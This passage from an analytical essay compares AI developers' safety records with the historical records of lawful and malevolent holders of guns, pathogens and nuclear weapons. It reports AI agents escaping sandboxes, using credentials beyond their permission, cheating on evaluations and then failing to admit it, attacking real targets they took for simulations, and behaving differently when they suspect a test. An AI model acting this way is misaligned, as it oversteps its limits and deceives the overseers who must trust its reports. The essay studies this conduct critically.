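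This is good evidence that a developer's choices affect what its AI will do, because the starting model was the same. It is weaker evidence about how two real companies differ, since both would normally remove some bad exercises and neither would deliberately train a product on 80 of them. Anthropic also ran the experiment itself, entirely in simulation.

The company had taken this kind of care before the incidents. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had begun to write notes to a "reviewer" who often didn't exist and to pile up disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. In April it froze changes to its training exercises for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the exercises for repair. Even so, human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of the automatic warnings. Anthropic plausibly suspects that the flaws it missed contributed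 to the break-ins, and that it would have had worse break-ins without this effort, though nobody can check the second claim.

Newer models do better on at least one relevant test. Anthropic put several models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and recorded how often they used login credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and its successor Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3%.

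Anthropic made both Mythos models and presumably meant equally well each time, so changes in how it trained them might explain the twelvefold difference, but its intentions can't. Progress has been uneven. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1, released between the two, was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and had read files outside its sandbox during a partner's test.

### Comparing developers

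If a developer's care matters, models from different developers should behave differently in the same test. AISI ran one such comparison, giving five leading models 475 attempts each at hacking exercises and looking for cheating. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that all five cheated. More capable models did not cheat more often than weaker ones, and AISI concluded that the rate depends more on how a developer trains and aligns a model than on how capable the model is. That supports Amodei, since developers choose how to train and align their models. But no developer had trained the cheating out, and AISI treats its counts as minimums because its monitor may have missed some cases.

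The exercise that went wrong in July is another comparison, though AISI did not intend it as one. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 forbidden actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. The figures by run look like this:

| Model | Runs | Runs with forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

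A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance if the runs were independent, but they weren't. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate, along with accounts that later agents found and used. GPT-5.6 Sol's only bad run involved a login token that another company's agent had left behind. The five other models may have behaved better or been less able to do damage.

The developers' reputations were a poor guide to these results. Anthropic's model did worst in AISI's exercise, despite the company's emphasis on safety. OpenAI's model did far more damage than anyone else's at Hugging Face. In Irregular's tests, Gemini stopped when it recognized a real company and Opus 4.7 did not, but the two models may have seen different clues. So licensing the company that had the best intentions would have given a regulator little assurance about how its next model would behave. Specific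 precautions, such as repairing bad exercises and monitoring tests as they run, seem to be a better guide than intentions.

### Why good results may mislead

A model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that when AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the model considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This doesn't mean the model believed it was being evaluated, and it might have behaved just as well without the suspicion.

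The figure still makes low rates of misbehavior hard to interpret. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of cases and behaves perfectly in all of them, but misbehaves in the rest. Its overall rate of misbehavior would be 4%, which looks like a success. Anthropic's 3.1% and AISI's 96% come from different tests, so combining them would not show how Mythos 5.2 behaves. But a result of about 3% is not enough to distinguish a model that nearly always behaves well from one that behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested.

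Suspecting that it is in a test can also make a model behave worse. In the July incidents, models attacked real targets partly because they thought the targets were part of an exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) weakens the case for treating these attacks as honest mistakes, as some people did. To test that explanation, the researchers rebuilt AISI's exercise as a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

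Asking a model about its conduct is also an unreliable check. In AISI's cheating study, models admitted cheating and called it wrong less than half the time. Some wrote almost no reasoning for the step where they cheated, and others considered whether an action was cheating and then took it.

A low rate of misbehavior is also less reassuring when a developer runs many agents. If each of 1,000 independent agents has a 1% chance of starting an attack that others might join, an attack is almost certain. Better safeguards that make each agent a hundred times less likely to start one reduce the overall chance to about 10%, but with 30,000 agents it rises to 95%. These probabilities are invented, but OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July tests, and the hundredfold reduction is roughly what it measured for its public safeguards. Monitors that stop the first attacker would help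 more than these figures indicate, because most of the agents at Hugging Face joined an attack that others had begun.

METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and found the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment."

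METR's judgment is a problem for Amodei's side. If the risk is low because the models are weak, rather than because Anthropic is careful, it will rise as the models improve unless care improves at least as quickly. METR did not conclude that Anthropic's care was useless, and a precaution can help without being sufficient. But a good record so far does not show that a company can manage a much stronger system.

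### What competition does to careful developers

Even a developer that knows how to make its AI safer may decide it doesn't have time to. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this problem mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams race to build a very powerful AI, and each chooses a level of safety, s, from 0, where its AI is certain to cause a disaster, to 1, where its AI is certain to be safe. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus s wins.

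A team scores 1 if it wins and its AI is safe. Everyone scores 0 if the winner's AI causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team scores 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it minds a rival's safe win as much as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's skill, with the leader ahead by L. To overtake, the follower has to cut its safety to just below s − L, where s is the leader's level. It would then win with a score of about s − L on average. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

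(1 − e)s ≥ s − L, which means s ≤ L/e

The leader chooses the highest level of safety that keeps the follower behind. This level is L/e, capped at 1, and the risk of disaster is 1 minus this level.

| | e = 1 (bitter enemies) | e = 0.5 | e = 0.2 (near indifference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small lead (L = 0.2) | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| Larger lead (L = 0.4) | 60% | 20% | 0% |

A leader that is neither reckless nor malevolent still gives up most of its safety when it has only a small lead over a bitter enemy, even though it could have built a perfectly safe AI. It expects the enemy to cut safety to almost nothing if that would win the race, and it can stay ahead only by taking a large risk first.

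Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that adding teams can increase the risk of disaster. If no team knows any team's skill, including its own, each chooses a safety level of M/(ne), up to a maximum of 1, where M is the range of possible skill, n is the number of teams and e is the enmity between them. With M = 2 and e = 1, two teams would choose complete safety, but five would each choose 0.4, which gives a 60% risk of disaster.

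They were surprised to find that giving teams more information also increases the danger. The two teams that chose complete safety without this information would run an average risk of about 42% if they could see each other's skill, because they would sometimes learn that the race was close. This weakens the hope that openness between rivals will make them calmer, but openness about safety could still help, since the result concerns only what teams know about each other's skill.

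The model favors careful developers by assuming that enough care removes the risk entirely, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny for a superintelligence. But it also puts careful developers at a disadvantage by leaving out customers who avoid unreliable products, laws that punish carelessness and employees who refuse to take part, all of which could reward a safer team. It also treats the race as a single contest with one winner, while real companies can watch a competitor's mistakes and change course.

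Companies in a real race have slowed down. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused a type of training on the models it was preparing for release, and it was still holding back its largest planned run at the end of August. Anthropic took similar steps, and in November Amodei announced a further training delay of at least six weeks, which he said no incident had prompted. The race model, read strictly, would not have predicted this unless the companies had comfortable leads or minded a rival's victory less than their public statements suggest.

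The delay may not give the world much more time. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. By that estimate, Anthropic is giving up roughly two weeks or more for each day gained. Its smaller-scale research continues during the delay, which may partly explain the difference.

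The six-week delay could achieve more than those two or three days. If Anthropic spends it making its own next model safer, that model may be less dangerous even though dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon. But the estimate suggests that one company cannot gain the extra year or two Amodei wants by pausing alone. Anthropic more or less agrees, and wrote in August that the industry should adopt a verifiable way to slow down together as soon as possible.

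### Results that would favor one side

The most useful experiment would give several developers' models the same tasks in conditions the models could not distinguish from ordinary use. The results would support Amodei's view if the more careful developers' models misbehaved much less, and if the gap persisted as all the models became more capable. His view would have further support if METR or a similar group judged a model capable enough to do catastrophic harm, but safe because of its training and safeguards.

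Yudkowsky and Soares's argument would be stronger if the gap closed as the models improved, if good behavior disappeared once models were confident that nobody was testing them, or if each repair fixed only the fault it was meant for. OpenAI says it is training its models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorized agents. If its next models do both and then cause trouble in some unrelated way, that will suggest that OpenAI is correcting habits one at a time without changing the models' goals.

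It would help to know what caused the misbehavior. The Decoder reports that METR has proposed having investigators examine whether misbehavior came from particular training runs and whether a developer's planned remedies would fix the cause. If investigators can find the cause, and removing it also improves behavior in new situations, the problem looks solvable through careful engineering. Wijk and colleagues could not settle this for the Hugging Face attack because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the origins of the behavior. It also excluded whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

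Testing has a statistical limit as well. If a model completes 3,000 independent trials without a failure, a developer can be about 95% confident that its failure rate in such conditions is below one in a thousand. To be as confident that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about three million such trials. Automated tests could perhaps reach that number, but only for situations that somebody had thought of testing, and nobody had written a test for what 1,200 agents would do with a message board.

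## How safe lawful holders of guns, pathogens and nuclear weapons have been

Developers have only a few years of experience with AI agents. Governments have been deciding for much longer who may buy a handgun or grow dangerous germs, and have argued for decades about which countries should have nuclear weapons. These records show how much harm officially approved holders still cause, and whether some of them are much safer than others.

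### Gun owners and the people they live with

Measuring exactly how much danger a gun adds to a home would require handing out guns at random, so David Studdert, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, and his colleagues looked for homes that went from having no handgun to having one. *Homicide Deaths Among Adult Cohabitants of Handgun Owners in California* (2022) followed 17.6 million registered voters, none of whom owned a handgun, for up to 12 years starting in October 2004. They all began the study living with at least one other adult in a home without handguns, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Californians Living with Handgun Owners Twice as Likely to Die by Homicide*. About 595,000 later began living with a lawful handgun owner, usually because somebody in the household bought a handgun.

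People who lived with gun owners died by homicide at 2.3 times the rate of people who lived with non-owners, and shootings accounted for most of the difference. They were shot dead at home by a spouse or partner at seven times the rate, and 84% of those victims were women. But homicide killed only 2,293 of the 17.6 million people in the study, or about one in 7,700, so the extra risk to any one person was small. The Los Angeles Times' *California adults who live with a gun owner face twice the risk* (2022) points out that the study left out children.

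It is hard to know how much of this the guns caused. Handgun buyers may already live in more violent households, or may buy a gun because somebody has threatened them. Studdert and his colleagues acknowledge that homes with and without guns may have differed in ways they could not observe. Some of the homes they counted as handgun-free may have contained a handgun, which would probably make the difference look smaller than it was.

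*Suicide Deaths Among Women in California Living With Handgun Owners* followed 9.5 million women who lived in handgun-free homes at the start of the study. Their suicide rate rose substantially after somebody they lived with acquired a handgun, and the whole increase came from suicides with firearms. The gun itself seems to have made a difference, because if these households had simply been unhappier than others, suicides by other methods should have risen too.

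The evidence on homicide is weaker than the evidence on suicide. *Household Firearm Ownership and Firearm Mortality* (Morral, Agniel and colleagues, 2024) tracked 16 demographic groups across the United States. When more households in a group owned guns, firearm suicides later increased, but firearm homicides did not. Averages over such large groups could hide a danger concentrated in a few homes, so this does not refute the California result.

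### Which buyers go on to commit crimes

The California studies compare homes with and without a gun, so they are mostly about the gun rather than who holds it. Wintemute, Drake and colleagues (1998), in *Prior Misdemeanor Convictions as a Risk Factor*, compared gun buyers with one another. They sampled 5,923 people under 50 who had legally bought handguns in California in 1977. Just over half had convictions for misdemeanors, which are less serious than felonies and usually carry at most a year in jail. The others had no criminal history. Both groups had passed a background check, because a misdemeanor did not generally disqualify a buyer.

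Over the next 15 years, 50% of the buyers with convictions were charged with a new crime, compared with 10% of the others. Allowing for age, sex and race, the buyers with convictions were 7.5 times as likely to be charged. Even men with a single conviction that involved neither guns nor violence were nearly five times as likely as men with clean records to be charged with a violent crime. Men with two or more convictions for violence were 15 times as likely to be charged with murder, rape, robbery or aggravated assault.

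Confounding matters less here because a conviction can be a useful warning without causing later crime. But the police may be quicker to arrest somebody they already know, which would exaggerate the difference. California had also destroyed the old criminal records of 2,555 potential subjects. When Wintemute and colleagues made the extreme assumption that none of these people ever faced another charge, the ratio for violent offenses among men fell from 6.1 to 1.2, although for the most serious violent crimes it was still 4.1. *Importance of categories of crime for predicting future violent crime* (Shev, Wright and colleagues, 2023) similarly found that, among legal buyers, an earlier arrest for simple assault was associated with 4.6 times the risk of a later arrest for firearm violence.

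These differences are between kinds of buyers and reveal little about the role of guns, because few of the assault charges specified the weapon and everyone in the study had a gun. The buyers with clean records also seem to have offended about as rarely as the general public, so there is no sign that buying a handgun led them to commit crimes.

It would be natural to conclude that a stricter background check would remove most of the danger. The numbers suggest otherwise. Wintemute and colleagues estimate how many of California's 1977 buyers under 50 belonged to each group, and multiplying by the rates of violent charges gives a rough total:

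| Buyers under 50 | Estimated number | Charged with a violent offense within 15 years | Implied number charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No criminal history | 118,560 | 4.4% | 5,200 |
| At least one misdemeanor conviction | 13,750 | 24.9% | 3,400 |

Buyers with clean records were individually far safer, but they were so numerous that they made up about 60% of those later charged with violence. Allowing for the destroyed records would probably raise that share. A rule against selling to anyone with a conviction would not have stopped any of the buyers with clean records, and whether it would have stopped the others depends on how well such a law works. So the choice of holder can matter a great deal even when most of the harm comes from people whom nobody had reason to turn away.

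### Accidents in laboratories

Most of the harm that disease laboratories do is accidental. Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, searched journals, databases and news reports. They found 309 people infected in laboratories, eight of whom died, and 16 pathogen escapes. Procedural errors caused 69% of the infections. Half the infections came from one kind of salmonella, which infected 109 people in a single outbreak, mostly students and staff in American teaching and clinical laboratories.

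Most of the 16 escapes made nobody ill. The worst began in 2019 at a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, that used expired disinfectant. That escape gave 10,528 people brucellosis, a bacterial disease that people usually catch from livestock.

These figures depend on what laboratories choose to report. The United States accounts for 238 of the 309 infections, probably more because American laboratories report openly than because they are careless. Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues (2025), in *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, counted 712 infections between 2000 and 2024. Three more years are unlikely to explain an increase that large, so the earlier search must have missed many cases. Neither count includes laboratories where nothing went wrong, so nobody can use them to work out how risky a typical laboratory is.

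In *Determinants of fatalities and secondary transmission in laboratory pathogen incidents, 1900-2025*, Dhawan, Lim and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1,126 incidents, which led to 81 deaths and 148 outbreaks of five or more cases. Deaths depended mainly on how virulent the pathogen was, while outbreaks depended more on the holder, through how and where people worked. CIDRAP's *Century-long analysis of biosafety incidents identifies strongest predictors of outbreaks, deaths* reports that the odds of an incident becoming an outbreak were 3.5 times as high in academic laboratories as in research laboratories. The strongest predictor was a failure to inactivate a pathogen fully before handling it.

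### A laboratory approved on its reputation

Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, fell ill in August 1978 and died of smallpox a month later. The world's last natural case had occurred in Somalia the previous October. Parker worked one floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. Her mother also caught the disease but recovered, and health officials prevented further spread by tracing, isolating and vaccinating Parker's contacts.

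A government advisory group sent an inspector to Henry Bedson's smallpox laboratory in Birmingham in 1976. The visit lasted half a day, and the inspector did not compare the laboratory with the safety code item by item. Shooter (1980), in *Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox Occurrence*, reports that the laboratory lacked an airlock, a shower and other features that the code called for. The inspector recommended approval anyway, partly because Bedson was "a very reputable, experienced and safety-conscious virologist."

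The approval covered smallpox work by four named people under Bedson's personal supervision. Within months he had taken on a professorship with heavy teaching and administrative duties, and he handed the experiments to a doctoral student who was not one of the four. She told investigators that he never supervised her work with the live virus. The laboratory began doing some of that work outside the safety cabinet, and people handled equipment elsewhere with gloves they had not disinfected. In the early summer of 1978, the laboratory was hurrying to examine 22 more strains before its smallpox work ended that December. The advisory group had asked to hear about significant changes, but nobody told it about these.

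Shooter was sure that Parker's infection came from the laboratory but unsure how it reached her. The most likely route was through a service duct to a room where she often used the telephone, but the exact route is still unknown. Safety regulators prosecuted the university, but the magistrates dismissed the case, and the university maintained that it had done nothing wrong.

Bedson had a reputation as a responsible holder when the inspector visited, but the approval remained in place after the conditions that had justified it no longer held. The laboratory may also have caused an earlier outbreak. In 1966 a mild form of smallpox infected 73 people in the region, and the first was probably a photographer who worked in the same studio that Parker later used. Bedson was already at the laboratory, which was growing that form of the virus at the time. Shooter thought the photographer's infection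 likely came from the laboratory, but that this was impossible to establish after twelve years. Nobody mentioned the outbreak during the 1976 inspection.

Shooter concluded that nobody should rely on skill and good behavior in place of physical barriers. An airlock and shower, which the laboratory lacked, would have made the bad habits harder to develop. For a regulator, requiring such barriers is better than simply looking for more careful professors.

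### A leak that a government denied

The following spring anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million people with a military microbiology facility. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues went there in 1992 and 1993 to investigate the cause, and reported their findings in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994). The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the researchers used gravestones, autopsy notes, interviews with relatives and a list of families who had received compensation.

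They identified 66 people who had died and 11 who had survived. They mapped where 66 of these patients had probably been during the first days of April, and 60 of the locations were in a narrow strip about four kilometers long, running from the military facility to the southern edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died in six villages farther along the same line. The wind had blown in that direction on Monday, April 2, but rarely during the rest of the month. Five of the patients normally lived and worked elsewhere, but had started military reserve classes next to the facility that Monday. An airborne leak explains this pattern very well, while contaminated meat would not.

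Kanatjan Alibekov, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons program, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. He thought hundreds of thousands might have died if the wind had been blowing toward the main part of the city. Nobody can check that figure, but the strip on the map shows that the wind's direction mattered.

The mistake was as ordinary as the expired disinfectant in Lanzhou, but secrecy set this holder apart. The Soviet Union had joined the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, and admitting the leak would have invited questions about what it was making. In Birmingham, the authorities traced the people at risk within days and an official inquiry investigated the laboratory. In Sverdlovsk, health workers handed out antibiotics and vaccinated people, but they also warned the public about meat while officials seized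 it at checkpoints. A holder's motives can therefore affect how much damage an accident does, even when they played no part in causing it.

### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody mailed letters containing anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organizations. At least 22 people contracted anthrax, and five died. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concludes that Bruce Ivins sent the letters and acted alone. Ivins was a scientist at the Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland, where he had clearance to work with anthrax.

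The government's case against Ivins began with genetic tests, which indicated that the spores in the letters descended from a flask of spores he had created and looked after. Investigators ruled out the others who had access to it. They also pointed to his unusual late hours in the laboratory shortly before each mailing, and to emails about his worsening mental health. They suggested that his motive was that his life's work appeared to be heading for failure unless something unexpected happened.

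No jury heard this evidence, because Ivins killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment. The investigators had earlier wrongly suspected Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the same laboratory. Their interest in him became widely known in 2002, and they later found that he had never had access to the flask.

Scientists have also questioned the link to the flask. In 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask as the source but did not prove it, according to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011). In KUNC's *FBI Faulted for Overstating Science in Anthrax Case* (2011), David Relman, the committee's vice chair, said the link was not definitive. The committee could not rule out other sources. The Associated Press (2011) reported that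 the committee did not contradict the FBI's conclusion about Ivins.

Even if Ivins was innocent, the spores very probably came from a lawful laboratory's stocks, whether an employee misused them or somebody else obtained them. The committee agreed that the letters contained the Ames strain, which scientists first isolated in Texas in 1981 and sent to the Army laboratory. The Justice Department says nobody has recorded another natural outbreak of the strain. By contrast, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which held anthrax without approval, sprayed it in Tokyo in 1993 and killed no one.

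When an institution holds the license, the danger can come from anyone inside it. As in Bostrom's thought experiment about homemade nuclear bombs, the risk grows with the number of people who have access, so even a well-intentioned institution may need to limit access and monitor its staff.

### Do more nuclear states make war less likely?

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought that the character of the holder mattered little for nuclear weapons. In his 1981 paper *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, he argued that a gradual increase in the number of nuclear states might make the world safer. Leaders start conventional wars because they hope to win with bearable losses. They cannot expect that against a country with nuclear weapons, since a few surviving warheads could destroy their largest cities. Even a small arsenal is enough to deter an attack, because an attacker could never be sure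 of finding every weapon.

For this to work, rulers only have to want to keep ruling a country that still exists, even if they are not kind or wise. Waltz thought the weapon would make almost any holder careful, which is in a sense the equal-risk claim in reverse.

Scott Sagan, another political scientist, replied that governments leave the handling of nuclear weapons to military organizations, which follow fixed routines, protect their own interests and tend to hide their mistakes. He and Waltz set out their disagreement in a 1995 book, also called *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. Sagan argued that deterrence is stable only if no country attacks a rival that is still building its first weapons, each side's weapons could survive a surprise attack, and nobody launches one by accident or without permission. He doubted that armed forces would reliably meet these conditions without strong civilian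 control, which some new nuclear states lack. In the early Cold War, some senior American officers favored preventive war against the Soviet Union, but civilian leaders rejected it.

Sagan's 1993 book *The Limits of Safety* describes a series of American near-accidents. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a military base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. This also triggered alarms at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm incorrectly, and it sounded the signal for fighter planes armed with nuclear weapons to take off. The pilots knew there would be no drills during the crisis, so they believed a war had begun. They were starting down the runway when an officer drove out and signaled them to stop.

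These planes were meant to shoot down bombers, so their takeoff would not have started a war by itself. But one of the world's most experienced nuclear forces had nearly sent up nuclear weapons by mistake because of a system designed to protect a base. Waltz could answer that somebody did stop the planes, and that no near-accident has led to a nuclear war. He also thought that countries with only a few weapons would find it easier to look after them.

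Sagan and Waltz also disagreed about the 1999 Kargil conflict, in which Pakistani troops crossed into Indian-controlled Kashmir a year after both countries had tested nuclear weapons. Sagan thought this showed that a military with nuclear weapons might take more risks, while Waltz emphasized that the fighting had stayed limited.

The record is too short to decide between them. There has been no nuclear war in the 77 years since the Soviet Union became the second nuclear power. If the chance were the same every year, that record would rule out, with 95% confidence, only an annual chance above about 3.8%. At 3.8% a year, the chance of a nuclear war in the next 50 years would be 86%. The record is also consistent with a chance close to zero, which is what Waltz's theory predicts. Nor can it show which of the nine nuclear states is the safest.

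### Whether the distinction is a prejudice

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson objected to sorting countries into safe and unsafe holders of nuclear weapons. His 1999 article *Nuclear Weapons and the Other in the Western Imagination* examines why American officials, experts and journalists thought poorer countries should not have the bomb. They commonly said that these countries could not afford it, that deterrence between them would be unstable, that they lacked the technical skill to keep it safe, and that their leaders were too rash or fanatical.

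Gusterson found similar faults in the United States, which had spent heavily on weapons while many of its citizens were poor, and whose bombers had crashed with nuclear bombs aboard. He concluded that Western experts were describing other countries as impulsive and childlike, much as colonial officials once had, and that this made the existing nuclear monopoly look natural. He did not recommend that more countries acquire the bomb, and someone who accepts his comparison could just as well conclude that nobody should have it.

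He is right that American accidents make it hard to treat the United States as a safe holder by definition. But faults on both sides do not show that the risks are equal, and a belief held out of prejudice can still be true. Sagan's argument largely avoids the criticism because he based it on American failures. He was also concerned with specific conditions rather than culture, such as who controls the armed forces, how much a country can spend on safety devices, and how little warning it would have of an attack. A missile could travel between India and Pakistan in a few minutes, for example.

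Holders can also differ in how well they prevent leaks, and Western holders have not always done better. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan copied designs for uranium centrifuges in the 1970s while working for a Dutch contractor, and later supplied the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The Dutch failed to protect the designs, and Pakistan either failed to stop Khan from selling the technology or chose not to.

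Gusterson's objection applies to Amodei's division of the world into democracies and authoritarian states. A critic in Current Affairs called this division childlike. Amodei can defend it by naming features anyone can check, such as courts that can overrule the government or a press that can report an accident. The contrast between Birmingham and Sverdlovsk suggests that such features matter. He would also have to accept that this defence would not cover a democracy that lost them.

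### From weapons and germs to AI

The Birmingham approval had become outdated, as had AISI's decision to leave internet access on during its tests. Developers replace their models every few months, so an approval for AI can become outdated even faster than Bedson's did. A license for AI would need to cover a particular system under particular conditions, and to lapse when either changed.

The gun studies suggest that regulators should look at what holders have done. In California, past convictions predicted later criminal charges fairly well, whereas the inspector could learn little from Bedson's reputation about how his laboratory would work two years later. But Wintemute and colleagues had data on thousands of gun buyers and 15 years of charges, while AI regulators have far fewer cases to study because only a few companies build the most powerful AI. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2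 also behaved very differently in the same test, so a developer's record with one model may be a poor guide to the next.

Guns and pathogens also have no goals. Smallpox virus may have drifted through a gap in a duct, and sealing the gap would have stopped it. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, searched for ways around the limits on them and shared what they found. Barriers for AI also have to keep up with whatever the AI learns to do, whereas a barrier that contains a virus today will probably still contain it next year. A capable AI system is therefore likely to be harder to contain than the laboratory record suggests.

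Waltz's argument is even harder to apply to AI. Deterrence works on rulers who control their weapons and expect the victim to know who attacked. A country that lost control of a superintelligence could not call off the attack, however much its leaders wanted to survive. The victim might also not know whom to blame. Investigators worked on the anthrax letters for seven years, and people still dispute the guilt of the suspect they identified.

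The biggest difference is that biologists know a good deal about safe practice. Investigators linked many laboratory accidents to broken rules, and Shooter believed that following the existing rules would have prevented the escape in Birmingham. Similarly, much of what went wrong in the AI tests of 2026 involved precautions that testers already knew how to take, such as closing an internet connection or turning on a monitor. A careful holder of these systems can follow good rules and will probably be safer for it. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that anyone could write such rules for a superintelligence today, and the record of guns, pathogens and nuclear weapons does not show that they are wrong.

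## How much harm malevolent people do when they get the technology

Lawful gun owners, laboratories and governments have mostly wanted to avoid disasters, so their records show little about what people who wanted to kill would do with the same technology. Few such people have had the skill to kill on a large scale. The case for keeping AI away from them depends partly on whether AI would give them that skill.

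### Motive and ability

Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that the danger of AI might depend on who holds it. For this argument, he sets aside loss of control and supposes that AI does what people ask and that anyone can rent a system as capable as a genius. He starts from an essay that the computer scientist Bill Joy wrote about 25 years earlier. Joy observed that building a nuclear weapon had required rare materials and protected information. He predicted that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would let individuals or small groups commit new kinds of abuse without rare materials or large facilities.

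Amodei takes from Joy the idea that mass killing requires both motive and ability, and adds that the same person may seldom have both. Somebody who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner with less to lose may want to kill many people and can carry out a school shooting, but probably cannot make a biological weapon. Amodei fears that an AI could give the loner a virologist's ability by guiding them through the work over weeks or months, much as technical support helps someone fix a computer.

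The number of people to worry about is

(population) × P(motive) × P(ability | motive)

where the last term is the share of people with the motive who also have the ability. Take a country of 100 million in which one person in 100,000 wants to kill as many people as possible. That makes 1,000 people. If one in 10,000 of them has the ability, the expected number of capable killers is 0.1, so there is probably nobody. If AI gave the ability to one in ten, there would be 100, although nobody had become more malevolent. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

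Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to count against the idea that ability and motive rarely coincide. Amodei replies that people who succeed at a difficult attack must be capable, regardless of how capable the others who wanted to try are. His reasoning is sound, but it also means we can't use the record of successful attacks to estimate how many unskilled people would attack if they had an easier method. His best evidence that such people exist is school shootings, which require little skill.

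Amodei thinks the best objection to worries about AI-assisted biological attacks is one he has rarely heard, that people who could carry out such an attack might not want to. It could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, does not suit the military fantasies of many violent men and would take months of patience. Murderers also tend to copy one another. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shootings became more common later, without any new technology to explain the change. Amodei would therefore bet against an attack happening as soon as one became widely possible. But he calls this "very flimsy protection," because fashions among murderers can change and ideological terrorists, such as the September 11 hijackers, will put in a great deal of time and effort.

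### A cult with money and a virologist

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that sprayed anthrax in Tokyo, had a motive to cause mass harm for years. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, first predicted an apocalypse and later tried to hasten one. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes a group with about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and millions of dollars to spend on weapons. The head of its biological program had done doctoral work in virology. Yet its biological attacks between 1990 and 1993 apparently harmed no one, not even the cult members who accidentally exposed themselves.

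The cult did better with chemistry. On March 20, 1995, it released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway. Thirteen people died and more than 5,500 were injured, according to Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. (Amodei counts 14 deaths but only "hundreds" of injuries.)

Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, concluded from the cult's failure that biological weapons may be far harder for terrorists to make than many people had claimed. Bleek largely agrees, and emphasizes tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and cannot easily get from a book. But he blames the cult's bungling as much as the difficulty of the task, and warns that a later group might be less inept. Asahara's own explanation was that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

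A good AI adviser might have made the difference, since the cult lacked the practical guidance that Amodei worries about. But Bleek thinks that whichever obstacle stopped the cult, several more lay behind it, so the adviser would have had to solve them all. The cult would also have had to follow the advice, and it might not have. Its members went to Serbia to search the inventor Nikola Tesla's archive for earthquake machines, and they tended to lose interest in a project when it became technically difficult.

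The failed attempts also gave the authorities warnings that they missed. Neighbors complained about a foul smell during one of the 1993 attempts, and the police took samples but did not test them until after the subway attack. If AI helped attackers succeed sooner, there would be fewer such warnings.

Bleek knows of only one other case in which anyone outside a government tried to make and spread anthrax or an airborne biological weapon, the American anthrax letters of 2001. The Justice Department blamed Bruce Ivins, who had the skill and access that Aum lacked. Two cases are far too few to support a rate. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) uses a wider set of chemical and biological attacks. It borrows an estimate from earlier studies that an attack that kills ten times as many people is about a third as likely. Large attacks are therefore rare, but if that pattern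 holds, they account for most of the expected deaths, because the death toll rises faster than the likelihood falls.

### Many holders, and the one who gets it wrong

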